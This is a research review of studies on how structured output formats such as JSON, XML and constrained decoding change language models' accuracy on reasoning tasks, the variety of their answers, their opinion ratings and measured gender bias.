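Two passes often scored higher than the original free-form response, which is unexpected if the second pass only changes the format. On the science questions, OLMo 3.1 32B scored 8 points higher with two passes than in free form. The second request may sometimes have made the model choose an answer when the first response had reached its length limit or never settled on one. In that case, some of the gain would come from having an answer to score rather than from preserving good reasoning.

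The formatting step can also fail. Even with a separate second pass for formatting, Qwen3-8B scored 36 points below its free-form accuracy on puzzles when it had to convert its answers to LaTeX using a grammar without examples. When it was given examples instead of the grammar, it scored 4.5 points above its free-form accuracy. The reasoning was already finished in both cases, so the loss must have come from the conversion. On writing tasks, using two passes reduced Qwen3-32B's loss from 6.8 points to 0.5, but reduced SmolLM3-3B's only from 6.8 to 4.2.

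The built-in reasoning setting does something similar in a single request, because the model reasons separately before it starts the formatted answer. With this setting on, no open model's structured answers averaged more than 3 points below its free-form answers on any of the three reasoning tests. Many current models reason like this by default, so results from models with reasoning turned off probably overstate how much a structured format lowers these models' scores. The setting didn't help with writing, where Qwen3-32B lost 8.4 points with it on.

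Lee and colleagues think that structured formats do harm by changing how much visible reasoning a model writes. Of about 110,000 structured answers, 71% were shorter than the same model's prose answer to the same question. When a model's prose answer was correct, its structured answer was most likely to be wrong if it was much shorter or much longer than the prose. The length of the hidden reasoning depended mostly on the question, not the format.

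The evidence for this explanation is only a correlation. Harder questions may produce both bigger differences in length and more errors. The models also answered each question only once per condition, with random sampling, so some correct prose answers would have been wrong on a second attempt in prose.

Two passes use roughly twice as many tokens and make the user wait longer. Nguyen and colleagues tested a version that added fewer than 15 tokens, in which the model reasons freely and then writes a trigger that turns on constrained decoding for the final answer. They also compared JSON with plain text for the second step of the two-pass method, using the same free-form reasoning for both. JSON did slightly better for all six models on Last Letter, so the format did not hurt performance once the reasoning was complete.

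### Closed models and logic puzzles

When nothing enforced the format, three of the four closed models in Lee and colleagues' study, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, each did slightly better on average with structured answers than with prose. Only GPT-5-nano, the oldest of the four, lost accuracy. The companies may have trained the newer models on structured output, but outsiders can't check this.

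GPT-5.4-nano did very badly when the software enforced a format other than JSON. Its MATH-500 score fell by 59 points with enforced XML but rose slightly with enforced JSON. Under the XML constraint, the model stopped working through the problems and filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." With the same XML prompt and constraint, GPT-5-nano scored 86.7%, compared with 29.5% for GPT-5.4-nano. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's training for structured output concentrated on JSON and didn't carry over to other formats.

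Structure helped most on the logic puzzles. Each puzzle gives clues, such as who lives next to the person with the cat, and the model has to find the combination that fits them all. Without enforcement, GPT-5.4-nano gained between 7 and 14 points, depending on the format, and Grok gained up to 12. For each model, Lee and colleagues read 100 cases in which the structured answer was right and the prose answer was wrong. Most of the prose failures were reasoning errors, not scoring mistakes. The researchers suggest that the template helped the models apply the clues more reliably.

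They describe this benefit as specific to the puzzles, but their own figures show Grok also gaining 1 to 6 points on MATH-500.

Some open models gained on the puzzles largely because the schema made them reason before answering. Nemotron 3 Nano tended to begin its prose answers with a table, which it filled in before working through the clues. With JSON, it reasoned first, and its accuracy rose by about 8 points. OLMo 3.1 32B guessed without any reasoning in 16% of its prose answers, and the required reasoning field prevented this. When Lee and colleagues excluded those guesses, most of OLMo's gains disappeared. For both models, an instruction to reason before answering might have worked as well as a schema.

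The four closed models are all small or fast versions from three companies, so their results provide little evidence about the largest models. Their resistance to losing accuracy when answering in a structured format may also depend on how hard the questions are. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that a Claude Haiku model lost 36 points on hard maths problems when it had to answer in JSON.

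## Experiments that match prompts and vary difficulty

In *Capacity, Not Format*, Hengxin Fan compares the JSON prompt with a prose prompt that asks for the same content, which Lee and colleagues didn't do.

### A prose prompt with the same content

Fan gave four models 100 problems from the hardest level of a collection of competition maths. There were four prompts:

- **Plain:** an 82-character request to think step by step and give a number.
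- **Matched prose:** a longer request for an account of the problem, the known values, the approach, the steps with checks, and the answer, in any format.
- **JSON:** a 1,774-character schema with fields for the same items.
- **XML:** the same fields in XML.

Nothing enforced the formats. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs in most cases. Fan gives no matched-prose result for GPT-4o.

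| Model | Plain | Matched prose | JSON | XML |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 | 89.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 | 58.7 |
| GPT-4o | 56.2 | – | 44.0 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 | 34.3 |

Sonnet 4.6 lost almost nothing. Haiku 4.5 lost 36 points with JSON. The longer request accounts for 8 of those points, and the change from prose to JSON accounts for the other 28. On GSM8K, where the problems are much easier, no format made a significant difference for any model.

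Fan attributes these results to spare capacity. A model that works through a problem in JSON also has to keep track of brackets, quotation marks and fields. The model can do both if the maths is manageable, but if the maths is close to its limit, it skips steps or makes more mistakes.

#### Answers that ran out of tokens

Most of Haiku 4.5's loss had a simpler cause. Fan limited each answer to 2,048 tokens, and with the JSON prompt Haiku 4.5 reached that limit on 49 of the 100 problems. It got 45 of those wrong, which accounts for nearly all its errors. Fan then raised the limit:

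| Prompt | Token limit | Accuracy | Answers that hit the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 2,048 | 88.7% | 0% |
| JSON | 2,048 | 52.5% | 49% |
| JSON | 4,096 | 81.7% | 9% |
| JSON | 8,192 | 84.0% | 2% |

When the limit was high enough for it to finish, Haiku 4.5 lost about 5 points instead of 36. Its JSON score at the highest limit was above its matched-prose score at the lowest (80.7%). The test of higher limits didn't include matched prose, so the 28-point gap between prose and JSON doesn't isolate the effect of JSON on Haiku 4.5's reasoning.

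A token limit can cause a drop of this size without any schema. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K and varied only the token limit. At 256 tokens, 59% of the answers were incomplete and accuracy was 51.6%. At 1,024 tokens, almost every answer was complete and accuracy was 93.2%. Any study that reports that a format lowers accuracy should therefore also report how many answers reached the limit.

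Sonnet 4.6 may have avoided this problem because it writes less. On the 77 problems that both Claude models solved with the plain prompt, its median answer was 94 tokens long, compared with 665 for Haiku 4.5, so Sonnet 4.6 had far more room for the extra fields.

GPT-4o-mini is better evidence for Fan's explanation. None of its answers reached the limit, and quadrupling the limit raised its JSON score only from 34% to 36%. Its 28-point loss must have another cause, and matched prose accounts for only about 9 of those points.

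Fan also examined 81 problems that a model solved with the plain prompt but not with JSON. GPT-4o most often made an arithmetic mistake (12 of 21 cases), while Haiku 4.5 most often left out reasoning (20 of 35). An answer that stops at the token limit would also lack reasoning, so Haiku 4.5's errors fit either explanation.

#### Smaller schemas and delayed formatting

Fan also tested JSON schemas of four sizes on the same problems. The plain scores differ slightly from those above because they come from separate runs.

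| Model | Plain | Answer field only | One reasoning field added | Structured steps | Full schema |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3 | 91.7 | 95.7 | 93.7 | 93.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0 | 89.7 | 90.3 | 86.0 | 55.3 |
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 17.0 | 58.7 | 54.3 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0 | 53.7 | 58.3 | 47.1 | 36.3 |

With a single reasoning field, no model lost as much as one point. The large losses came with the full schema, which was ten times as long as the next largest. It also had more fields and more nesting, so the test can't show which of these differences caused the losses.

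GPT-4o scored 17% when the schema had only an answer field. This is a different kind of failure, because that schema has no place for reasoning. The other three models kept most of their accuracy, possibly because they could still reason outside the JSON.

Sonnet 4.6's 93% with the full schema is uncertain, because the model scored 60% and 63% when Fan repeated that condition later. Its scores in the other conditions stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's service and keeps the original figure. But the drop appeared only with the long schema, so the format could equally be the cause, in which case it lowers Sonnet 4.6's accuracy too.

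Fan then tested delayed formatting, in which a single prompt tells the model to reason in ordinary text and then write the JSON. Like the two-pass method, this recovered most of the lost accuracy. Haiku 4.5 scored 82.0%, compared with 54.3% when it reasoned inside the JSON and 89.0% with the plain prompt. GPT-4o-mini scored 56.7%, compared with 37.4% inside the JSON and 59.6% with the plain prompt.

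These gains may not all come from the delay. The delayed prompt was 522 characters long, too short to contain the full schema, so it must have described a simpler object. Haiku 4.5 did well with simple schemas even without a delay.

#### Forced function calling

Fan compared several ways of getting structured output from GPT-4o-mini on the same problems:

| Method | Accuracy | Typical length in tokens |
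| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain prompt | 60% | 752 |
| JSON mode, no schema | 51% | 436 |
| Full schema in the prompt | 34% | 852 |
| Forced function call | 10% | 328 |

When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to call a function, the model wrote only the function's inputs, with no reasoning before them, and its accuracy fell to 10%. When it could choose whether to call the function, it did so on only 8 of the 100 problems and scored 57%. GPT-4o, given the same choice, wrote both ordinary text and a function call on 70 problems and also scored 57%, about the same as with the plain prompt. The drop therefore came from the loss of written reasoning, not from function calling itself.

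#### A possible loss for Opus 4.7

Fan suggests that Lee and colleagues' questions were too easy to reveal a drop in accuracy from formatting in newer closed models. Fan tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 133 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition. Accuracy was 96.2% with the plain prompt and 91.0% with JSON, a loss of 5.3 points.

Opus 4.7 solved ten problems only with the plain prompt and three only with JSON, a net difference of seven. If the format made no difference, each of these 13 problems would be equally likely to fall on either side, and a split at least this uneven would happen 9.2% of the time (McNemar's test, p = 0.092). The result isn't significant at the usual 5% level.

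Opus 4.7 also lost 4 points on the GPQA Diamond science questions, which again wasn't significant. Combining the two tests gives p = 0.024, but Fan chose that combination after seeing the results. Adding 500 maths questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test on which JSON made almost no difference, raises p to 0.17. With extended thinking on, Opus 4.7 lost only 2.3 points on AIME.

Fan advises that structured output is safe when a model scores above 90% without it. Opus 4.7 scored 96% without it, so the AIME loss, even if real, does not fit this advice well.

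### Varying the format and the instruction separately

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (2025, revised 2026). They gave GPT-4o questions from eight datasets covering maths, letter puzzles, object tracking, credit decisions, computer networks and code.

Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer in plain text, JSON, XML and YAML. Every version asked for the reasoning and the answer in nearly the same words. They also varied the system prompt. The standard prompt told the model to act as a suitable expert, such as a maths teacher, while the others told it to approach the problem as a chef, a detective, a judge or an artist.

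The researchers tested every question with every combination of format and role, so they could check whether a difference came from the format, the role or both. If they had compared average scores under a single instruction, they might have mistaken a quirk of that instruction for an effect of JSON.

The analysis has three steps:

1. For each role, McNemar's test compares plain text with one structured format, question by question. Stouffer's method then combines the five results into one, with an allowance for their all using the same questions.
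2. Cochran's Q test, which extends McNemar's test to more than two versions, checks whether the role makes a difference.
3. If both the format and the role have an effect, a regression checks whether they are statistically linked among answers with the same outcome.

The eight datasets and three formats make 24 comparisons. Yuan and colleagues judged each at two thresholds, 5% and 10%, which gives 48 "scenarios". The format had no significant effect in 43 of them.

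The other five scenarios come from only three comparisons. JSON lowered accuracy on object tracking from 99.2% to 96.5%. YAML raised accuracy on Last Letter from 94.0% to 97.7%. It also lowered accuracy on a test of whether code compiles from 83.1% to 79.1%, but that drop was significant only at the 10% threshold. If formats never mattered, 24 independent comparisons would still produce about one significant result at the 5% threshold and two or three at the 10% threshold. There were two at 5% and three at 10%, so even these effects could be due to chance.

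#### What a result without significance means

A test that finds no significant difference may have too few questions to detect one. Suppose a model answers the same 200 questions in prose and in JSON. In JSON, it gets 16 questions wrong that it got right in prose, and 6 right that it got wrong in prose. Its accuracy is 5 percentage points lower in JSON, but McNemar's test gives p = 0.052, so a researcher using the 5% threshold would record no effect.

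Several of the datasets were small. Yuan and colleagues used 200 questions each for maths, object tracking and code, 150 for Last Letter and only 40 for computer networks. On those 40, GPT-4o averaged 25% in plain text and 33% in JSON, yet this 8-point difference counts as one of the comparisons with no effect. Testing five roles adds some information, but less than new questions would.

The two credit datasets give firmer evidence because they have 1,782 items each. GPT-4o's average accuracy with JSON was within about one point of its plain-text accuracy on both. On one of them, however, it answered only 48% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, so there was little skill for JSON to reduce. To show that a format is harmless, researchers would need an equivalence test like Khatri's.

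Other models were more sensitive than GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 fell from 98.5% to 85.9% on object tracking with JSON, a highly significant loss. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 84.1% to 60.3% on GSM8K, even though the analysis included only questions it had answered in the correct format. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, showed no significant loss on any of the three datasets Yuan and colleagues tested it on.

They also tested GPT-4o with function calling and found only one format effect, an improvement on Last Letter. Their function had a reasoning input before the answer input, which may be why GPT-4o avoided the collapse that Fan saw in GPT-4o-mini.

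### Three kinds of constraint

Nguyen and colleagues held more fixed than either of these studies, changing only the constraints on the decoder. Ten of their eleven open models, with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters, solved the problems, and the other converted answers in the two-pass tests. The constraints were of three kinds:

- **Format constraints** require valid JSON but allow any text as the answer.
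- **Validity constraints** also exclude impossible answers. An AIME answer must be an integer from 0 to 999, and a Last Letter answer must have exactly four letters, one for each name.
- **Reasoning constraints** control how the model reasons. In this study, they forced the reasoning to begin with "Let's think step by step".

The table gives some of the results on Last Letter, in percent. In the rows marked "prose first", the model reasoned freely and wrote only its final answer in JSON.

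| Model and method | No constraint | Format constraint | Format and validity constraints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3-8B, prose first | 53.6 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, prose first | 93.9 | 94.7 | 95.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, all in JSON | 75.6 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, all in JSON | 23.1 | 86.7 | 88.9 |

Format constraints made little or no difference when a model already followed the format. They could raise scores enormously when it didn't, as with Qwen3.5-9B, but probably mostly by making correct answers readable to the scoring program. In the clearest example, Gemma2-9B scored 0% on GSM8K in JSON without constraints, because only 0.2% of its answers were readable, and 86.7% with format and validity constraints.

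Validity constraints helped more consistently, by up to 17.4 points for Llama3-8B. Some of these gains came only from tidying up an answer, such as turning "H E N E" into "hene". Others came from correcting a real mistake. In one case, the model derived the letters o, y, a and a, but then wrote "oya". The four-letter rule forced it to add another letter, which was correct.

These gains are real but hard to generalise. The four-letter rule gives the decoder information about the answer that the schema alone would not. Few fields in ordinary business data have such a strict rule, and Nguyen and colleagues tested validity constraints mainly on letter puzzles.

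Reasoning constraints usually helped on GSM8K and AIME, but they lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on AIME by 6.6 points. A developer can't easily predict which opening will help a particular model.

#### The same puzzle with more names

Nguyen and colleagues also wrote a harder version of Last Letter with eight names instead of four. It tests spare capacity quite well, though they didn't design it for that, because the task and format stay the same while the difficulty rises. The table compares reasoning in prose with reasoning inside a JSON field. Both methods give the final answer in JSON and use format and validity constraints.

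| Model | Four names, prose | Four names, JSON | Gap | Eight names, prose | Eight names, JSON | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 95.7 | 93.3 | 2.4 | 83.9 | 81.1 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 92.8 | 88.9 | 3.9 | 70.5 | 62.7 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.8 | 87.3 | 1.5 | 64.8 | 63.1 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.4 | 79.6 | -3.2 | 47.3 | 39.6 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 75.5 | 69.1 | 6.4 | 38.4 | 20.4 | 18.0 |
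| Qwen3-4B | 59.6 | 56.7 | 2.9 | 33.4 | 19.1 | 14.3 |

On the harder puzzle, the gap grew by 4 to 12 points for four of these six models and barely changed for the other two. The token limit can't explain the larger gaps, since at least 99% of those four models' constrained JSON answers to the eight-name puzzles were complete and readable.

The remaining four models had lost between 13 and 69 points with four names. Llama3-8B, for example, scored 71.0% when it reasoned in prose and 2.0% when it reasoned in JSON. The gaps between prose and JSON shrank with eight names because these models had less accuracy to lose. This agrees with Fan's expectation that a format lowers accuracy little on very easy or impossible questions and most on those in between.

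Some of the gaps are smaller than the variation between prompt wordings, and the two methods' prompts weren't identical. Still, this is better evidence for spare capacity than Haiku 4.5's 36-point loss.

### How far the results agree

Haiku 4.5 seems to be the clearest contradiction, since it lost nothing in Lee and colleagues' study and 36 points in Fan's. But the conditions were very different:

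| | Lee and colleagues | Fan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maths problems | 500, of mixed difficulty | 100, from the hardest level |
| Content of the schema | Reasoning and answer | Problem, known values, approach, checked steps and answer |
| Token limit | 8,192 | 2,048 |
| Free-form accuracy | 91.8% | 88.7% |
| Change with JSON in the prompt | +1.1 points | -36.2 points |

Fan's follow-up tests largely reconcile the two studies. Compared with the plain prompt, Haiku 4.5 scored 4 points higher with a short schema and 5 points lower with the full schema and 8,192 tokens. The large loss therefore seems to have required both a long schema and a tight token limit. Harder problems probably contributed by making the solutions longer, but they can't be the main cause, because Haiku 4.5 could solve most of them when it had enough tokens.

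Yuan and colleagues' results fit this account too. They used a short schema, and GPT-4o already scored about 95% on several of the datasets, so a large drop in score was unlikely. Fan found no significant effect on GSM8K either.

High accuracy in prose doesn't guarantee, however, that a model will stay accurate when it has to follow a format. Object tracking is the clearest example. GPT-4.1 fell 13 points from 98.5% on this task, and in Fan's study GPT-4o-mini fell 24 points from 90%. Castillo's largest loss was also on object tracking. A model has to follow every swap in order, so it may do very well when it writes them all down but badly when a format leads it to skip some. If so, accuracy in prose is a poor measure of a model's spare capacity.

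Fan's statistics also support this. Across four models and four of the harder benchmarks, models that did better on the other benchmarks tended to lose less accuracy to JSON on a given benchmark (p = 0.004). But the rank correlation was only 0.50, where 1 would be a perfect match. Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 were equally accurate on the maths problems with the plain prompt, yet only Haiku 4.5 became much less accurate with JSON. Fan can explain this by Haiku 4.5's longer solutions, but that explanation requires "capacity" to mean skill in some cases and brevity in others.

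A company's training for structured output may matter as much as general ability. *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools* (2026) compared how well models chose tools in structured output and in ordinary language. GPT-5 did about equally well with both. Gemini 2.5 Pro did 34 points better with structured output, while a Claude Sonnet model scored only 18.8% with it. Spare capacity alone is unlikely to explain such different results from strong models.

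Structure can also help on easy questions and stop helping on hard ones. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tested models that grade other models' use of tools. With one pair of models, grades from a JSON prompt matched the correct grades more often than grades from a free-form prompt, by 4.8 to 6.5 points. With another pair, the JSON prompt was ahead by 3.9 points on easy items and 2.4 on medium ones, but behind by 0.8 on hard ones.

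Researchers still disagree about whether requesting a format in the prompt or enforcing it during decoding does more harm. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' results, Llama3-8B scored 0% on Last Letter in unconstrained JSON and 2% in constrained JSON, so enforcement can't have caused the large gap between its JSON and prose scores. Verma takes the opposite view in a chapter titled "The Format Tax Is the Decoder, Not the Request". Both views may be right for different models and software, so developers have reason to measure the two effects separately on their own systems.

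### Tests on newer models

Recent models have shown little or no loss so far, but mostly on tasks that are easy for them. In *Three-way*, a test in the software company GitKraken's benchmark, a model must resolve a conflict between three versions of an author's name. Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all gave the right answer with and without a JSON schema. The prompt lists the three names and specifies which one to keep, so almost any format would have worked.

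*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 1,080 decision tasks. Adding an explicit JSON requirement raised its accuracy from 95.5% to 98.3%. All of the net gain came from matching tasks, where correct answers rose from 231 to 264 out of 270. In each of the other three task types, the number correct stayed the same or fell by one.

*Prove What You Can* (2026) reports a harder test that uses logic problems and models including Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Its schema has many parts, but each goal, derivation and verdict begins with a free-text reasoning field. Accuracy was within 0.1 points of ordinary step-by-step reasoning on one dataset and 0.4 to 1.4 points higher on the others. The structured prompt also changed how the models approached the problems, which could have hidden a small loss of accuracy caused by the format. Even so, the result suggests that a long schema need not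 lower accuracy if it allows reasoning at each step.

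## Experiments on questions with no single right answer

When a model has to name a tree or give its view on a housing project, there is no single correct answer to score, but a required format can still change what the model says. To find out whether it does, researchers compare which answers models choose in different formats and how varied those answers are.

### Measuring variety in bits

Surprisal and entropy both measure variety in bits. The surprisal of an answer depends on how common it is, and entropy is the average surprisal of all the answers:

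```
surprisal(answer) = -log2(the answer's share of all answers)
entropy           = average surprisal, weighted by share
```

An answer that makes up half of the total has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each further halving of its share adds another bit. Suppose a group of models names trees, first in plain text and then in JSON:

| Answer | Share in plain text | Surprisal | Share in JSON | Surprisal |
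| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| oak | 50% | 1 | 75% | 0.42 |
| maple | 25% | 2 | 12.5% | 3 |
| pine | 12.5% | 3 | 12.5% | 3 |
| birch | 12.5% | 3 | 0% | – |
| **Entropy** | | **1.75** | | **1.06** |

The entropy falls by 0.69 bits because more of the JSON answers are "oak". If every answer were "oak", the entropy would be zero.

A single model can also be scored by the average surprisal of its answers, calculated from how often the other models gave each answer. If the other models answered as in the plain-text column, a model that always said "pine" would score 3 bits and one that always said "oak" would score 1. Both models always repeat themselves, yet their scores differ, because the score measures how unusual a model's answers are rather than how often it repeats them.

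### Forty-four models and 31 prompts

Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, used this score to compare formats. Thirty prompts asked for an example of a category, such as a tree or a cheese, and one was just "Pick a word." Each of the 44 models answered every prompt four times in each format. The plain-text prompts ended with "Reply with one word only", and the others asked for a format such as JSON with a single field called `word`, but no format was enforced.

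The average score fell from 1.80 bits in plain text to 1.58 in JSON (p = 0.0002), so a typical answer's share of the other models' answers rose from about 29% to 33%. XML lowered the average score by 0.19 bits. Each format lowered the entropy of all the models' answers to a prompt by an average of 0.20 bits.

The effect was larger when the models could pick any word. "Serendipity" made up 41% of the answers in plain text and 64% in JSON, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36.

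| Requested format | Change in average score (bits) | Share of "serendipity" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain text | – | 41% |
| JSON | -0.22 | 64% |
| XML | -0.23 | 59% |
| YAML | -0.09 | 65% |
| CSV | -0.09 | 52% |
| Square brackets | +0.13 | 41% |

The score changes in this table leave out models that used the format correctly less than 90% of the time, so the XML figure differs slightly from the one above. Without this filter, a Granite model that almost never produced valid CSV seemed to become much more original, because its malformed replies looked like unusual answers.

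The changes for YAML and CSV were not statistically significant. Square brackets, as in `[oak]`, significantly increased variety. Parikh speculates that the brackets look like a fill-in-the-blank game, but did not test this.

Asking for JSON mostly made popular answers more popular. The most common answer stayed the same for 28 of the 31 prompts. For the other three, where the plain-text favourite had been weak, butterfly replaced ant, Monopoly replaced chess, and tango replaced salsa.

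The models with the most unusual answers tended to change most. DeepSeek-V3.2's score halved, from 2.63 to 1.32 bits, while the score of Claude Sonnet 5, whose answers were already typical, fell by only 0.05 bits. Considered individually, six of the 44 models changed significantly, all towards more typical answers. The results for the other models are too noisy to rank.

Most models varied their own answers almost as much in JSON as in plain text. In four attempts at the same prompt, a model gave an average of about 1.7 different answers in plain text and 1.6 in JSON. Variety fell mainly because different models gave the same answer more often in JSON. For a developer who uses only one model, switching to JSON may therefore change the most common answer but reduce variety only slightly.

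Claude Fable 5 never named cerulean as a colour in 20 plain-text replies but named it in all 20 JSON replies. Both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra always chose mango as their fruit in plain text. In JSON, Fable 5 still chose mango 19 times out of 20, while Terra chose apple every time. Parikh retested 144 such cases where a model had repeatedly avoided the most common answer, and asking for JSON significantly changed the results in 76 of them.

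Enforcing the schema had almost no effect beyond that of asking for JSON. For the 36 models whose providers supported enforcement, the average score was 1.79 bits in plain text, 1.56 when the prompt asked for JSON, and 1.53 when the schema was also enforced. Lee and colleagues likewise found that the request caused most of the loss of accuracy in open models.

The one-word limit probably didn't create the models' shared favourites. In *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), a larger study of 105 models, "oak" made up 94% of the answers with the limit and 95% without it. But the limit did affect names, changing the most common painter from Vincent van Gogh to Picasso. A schema that limits the length of a field might change answers in the same way.

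### Does training for tool use explain the effect?

Parikh attributes the loss of variety mainly to training for tool use. In that training, models learn to write JSON and XML to call functions, and a conventional value is usually the safest choice. They mostly encounter YAML and CSV as text to read, so they would be less likely to associate those formats with conventional answers.

The instructions for all four data formats used the name `word`, so that name can't explain why only JSON and XML had a clear effect. Instruction length can't explain it either, because the CSV instruction was the longest. The difference between JSON and YAML was itself significant, which is better evidence that their effects differ than a significant result for one and a non-significant result for the other.

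However, YAML concentrated the answers to "Pick a word" as much as JSON did. Models may also have learned from ordinary training text that data fields tend to contain standard values, and Parikh thinks both kinds of learning play a part. The instructions for each format had only one wording, so quirks of that wording could also have affected the results.

A direct test would give the same prompts to a model before and after its training in tool use. Parikh compared training stages in the larger study, but only with plain-text prompts. The biggest move towards other models' favourite answers came during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example responses, and later stages changed little.

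*The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) also links structure with less variety. It tested five small models on the same tasks with and without the markers that normally separate the turns of a chat. All five continued stories in more varied ways without the markers. Replacing the markers with meaningless ones recovered only some of the variety, so the models' familiarity with the usual markers can't be the whole explanation. The experiment changed the structure of the input, though, and a schema for the output may work differently.

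### Yes-or-no questions and rating scales

A schema for collecting opinions has to define the possible answers, and how it defines them can change the opinion a model gives. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' responses to statements about values. The average rate of support was 74.5% on a continuous scale but 60.7% when the models had to answer yes or no, with "yes" meaning support. The researchers found no significant preference for the word "no", but their estimate was too imprecise to exclude one.

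Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, found a more extreme case. They asked three language models whether one business model was better than another, 20 times in each answer format. GPT-4o-mini almost always answered "no" when it had to choose between yes and no, but leaned towards "yes" on a five-point scale and when it gave a probability from 0 to 100. The smaller reasoning model o4-mini was more consistent. These results come from a single pair of business models, so they don't show how often such reversals happen.

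Asking for several judgments in one schema can also change them. Camuffo and colleagues had four models rate a business plan on ten criteria, each from 0 to 100, either in ten separate requests or in one JSON object. GPT-4o's ratings of the plan's investment potential differed by an average of 14 points between the two formats. Reordering the ten fields moved GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the team by about 12 points and GPT-5's by about 4. Again, the experiment used only one business plan.

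In multilingual surveys, even "yes" can be ambiguous. Asked "You don't eat meat?", a vegetarian would usually say "no" in English and "yes" in Japanese. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) warns that a yes-or-no score mixes a model's judgment with its way of answering, and that the mixture can vary between languages. Researchers might then mistake a difference in grammar for a difference in values.

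### Explaining before or after choosing

Putting a reasoning field before the answer often improves accuracy on maths problems. On opinion questions, it can change the answer, but there is no standard for judging which answer is better.

In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) had models answer a survey about affordable housing. Each prompt gave a respondent's political party and whether they rented or owned their home. The models then indicated how much they supported a project either an eighth of a mile or two miles away, and how they would vote on it.

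Three models answered 90 matched sets of prompts in three ways: with a choice only, with a choice followed by a short explanation, and with the explanation first. The table shows how often the choices given with an explanation differed from those given alone, out of 360 comparisons for each model.

| Model | Explanation after the choice | Explanation before the choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% |
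| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% |

Each run was a fresh generation, so some choices would have changed even if the model had not written an explanation. The middle column gives a rough idea of how many, because an explanation written after a choice can't influence that choice. Compared with that column, explaining first had a large effect on Gemma and Qwen but a smaller one on Phi-4, whose choices were already unstable.

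The direction of the changes also differed. Gemma became less supportive of the housing, and its average score fell by 0.36 points on a four-point scale. Almost 30% of Phi-4's choices changed, but its average hardly moved because about as many answers became more supportive as less.

The models mentioned the distance to the project 14 to 34 percentage points more often when they explained themselves first. Writing about distance may have given it more weight in the choice, but Cai and colleagues did not test whether the content of the explanations caused the changes.

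### Gender bias in three answer formats

*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) tests whether the answer format affects measurements of gender bias. It uses 360 questions from BBQ, a standard test of social bias. Half are ambiguous. For example, a passage might mention a man and a woman without saying which is the scientist, and then ask who the scientist is. The right response is that there isn't enough information, but the test also measures which person a model tends to choose when it picks someone anyway.

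Three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered in three formats. They chose from a list that included "unknown", rated their agreement with a statement, or wrote a free-form answer. The table shows their bias scores on the ambiguous questions. A score of +100 means the model always gives the stereotyped answer, and -100 means it always gives the opposite.

| Model | Multiple choice | Agreement scale | Free-form |
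| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | +16.4 | +2.8 | +1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +15.7 | +2.5 | +7.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +10.8 | -0.1 | +9.2 |

Mistral was the most biased of the three in multiple choice and the least biased in free-form answers, mainly because it declined to pick anyone in 97.5% of its free-form answers, compared with 63.5% in multiple choice. Another language model sorted the free-form answers into categories and sometimes marked a real choice as "unknown", so the free-form scores may understate the bias.

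The low scores on the agreement scale are misleading. Gemma strongly agreed with the stereotype in 24.4% of its ratings, but equally strong ratings in the other direction cancelled these out. The scale also had no "unknown" option, so the researchers had to treat ratings near the middle as "unknown".

Even within multiple choice, the order of the options affected scores. On questions with labels such as "man" and "woman", Mistral's ranged from +7.4 to +30.7 depending on the order.

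Merzlyakova and colleagues also compared the models' answers with those of people in US opinion surveys. Gemma's answers were furthest from people's in multiple choice and closest on the agreement scale. Part of that reversal comes from the calculation, which averaged the scale ratings before comparing them with people's choices.

### Emotional framing in JSON and free text

Chun and Elkins (2026) found almost no effect of format in *The Paradox of Robustness*, which tests whether emotional stories sway models that have to apply fixed rules. In one case, a mortgage applicant has a credit score of 672 and the rules require 680. The prompt adds either a moving account of the applicant's hardship or a neutral passage of about the same length. Neither changes the credit score, so the model should refuse the application both times.

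Chun and Elkins compared JSON with free text in 5,760 trials to check whether JSON was protecting the models from emotional influence. Eight models decided nine cases, 20 times in each condition. The emotional stories lowered the approval rate by 0.5 percentage points in JSON and 0.8 in free text, and the reported difference between the formats was only 0.2 points. In a separate test, cutting the JSON schema from four fields to two changed the effect of the stories by 0.8 points.

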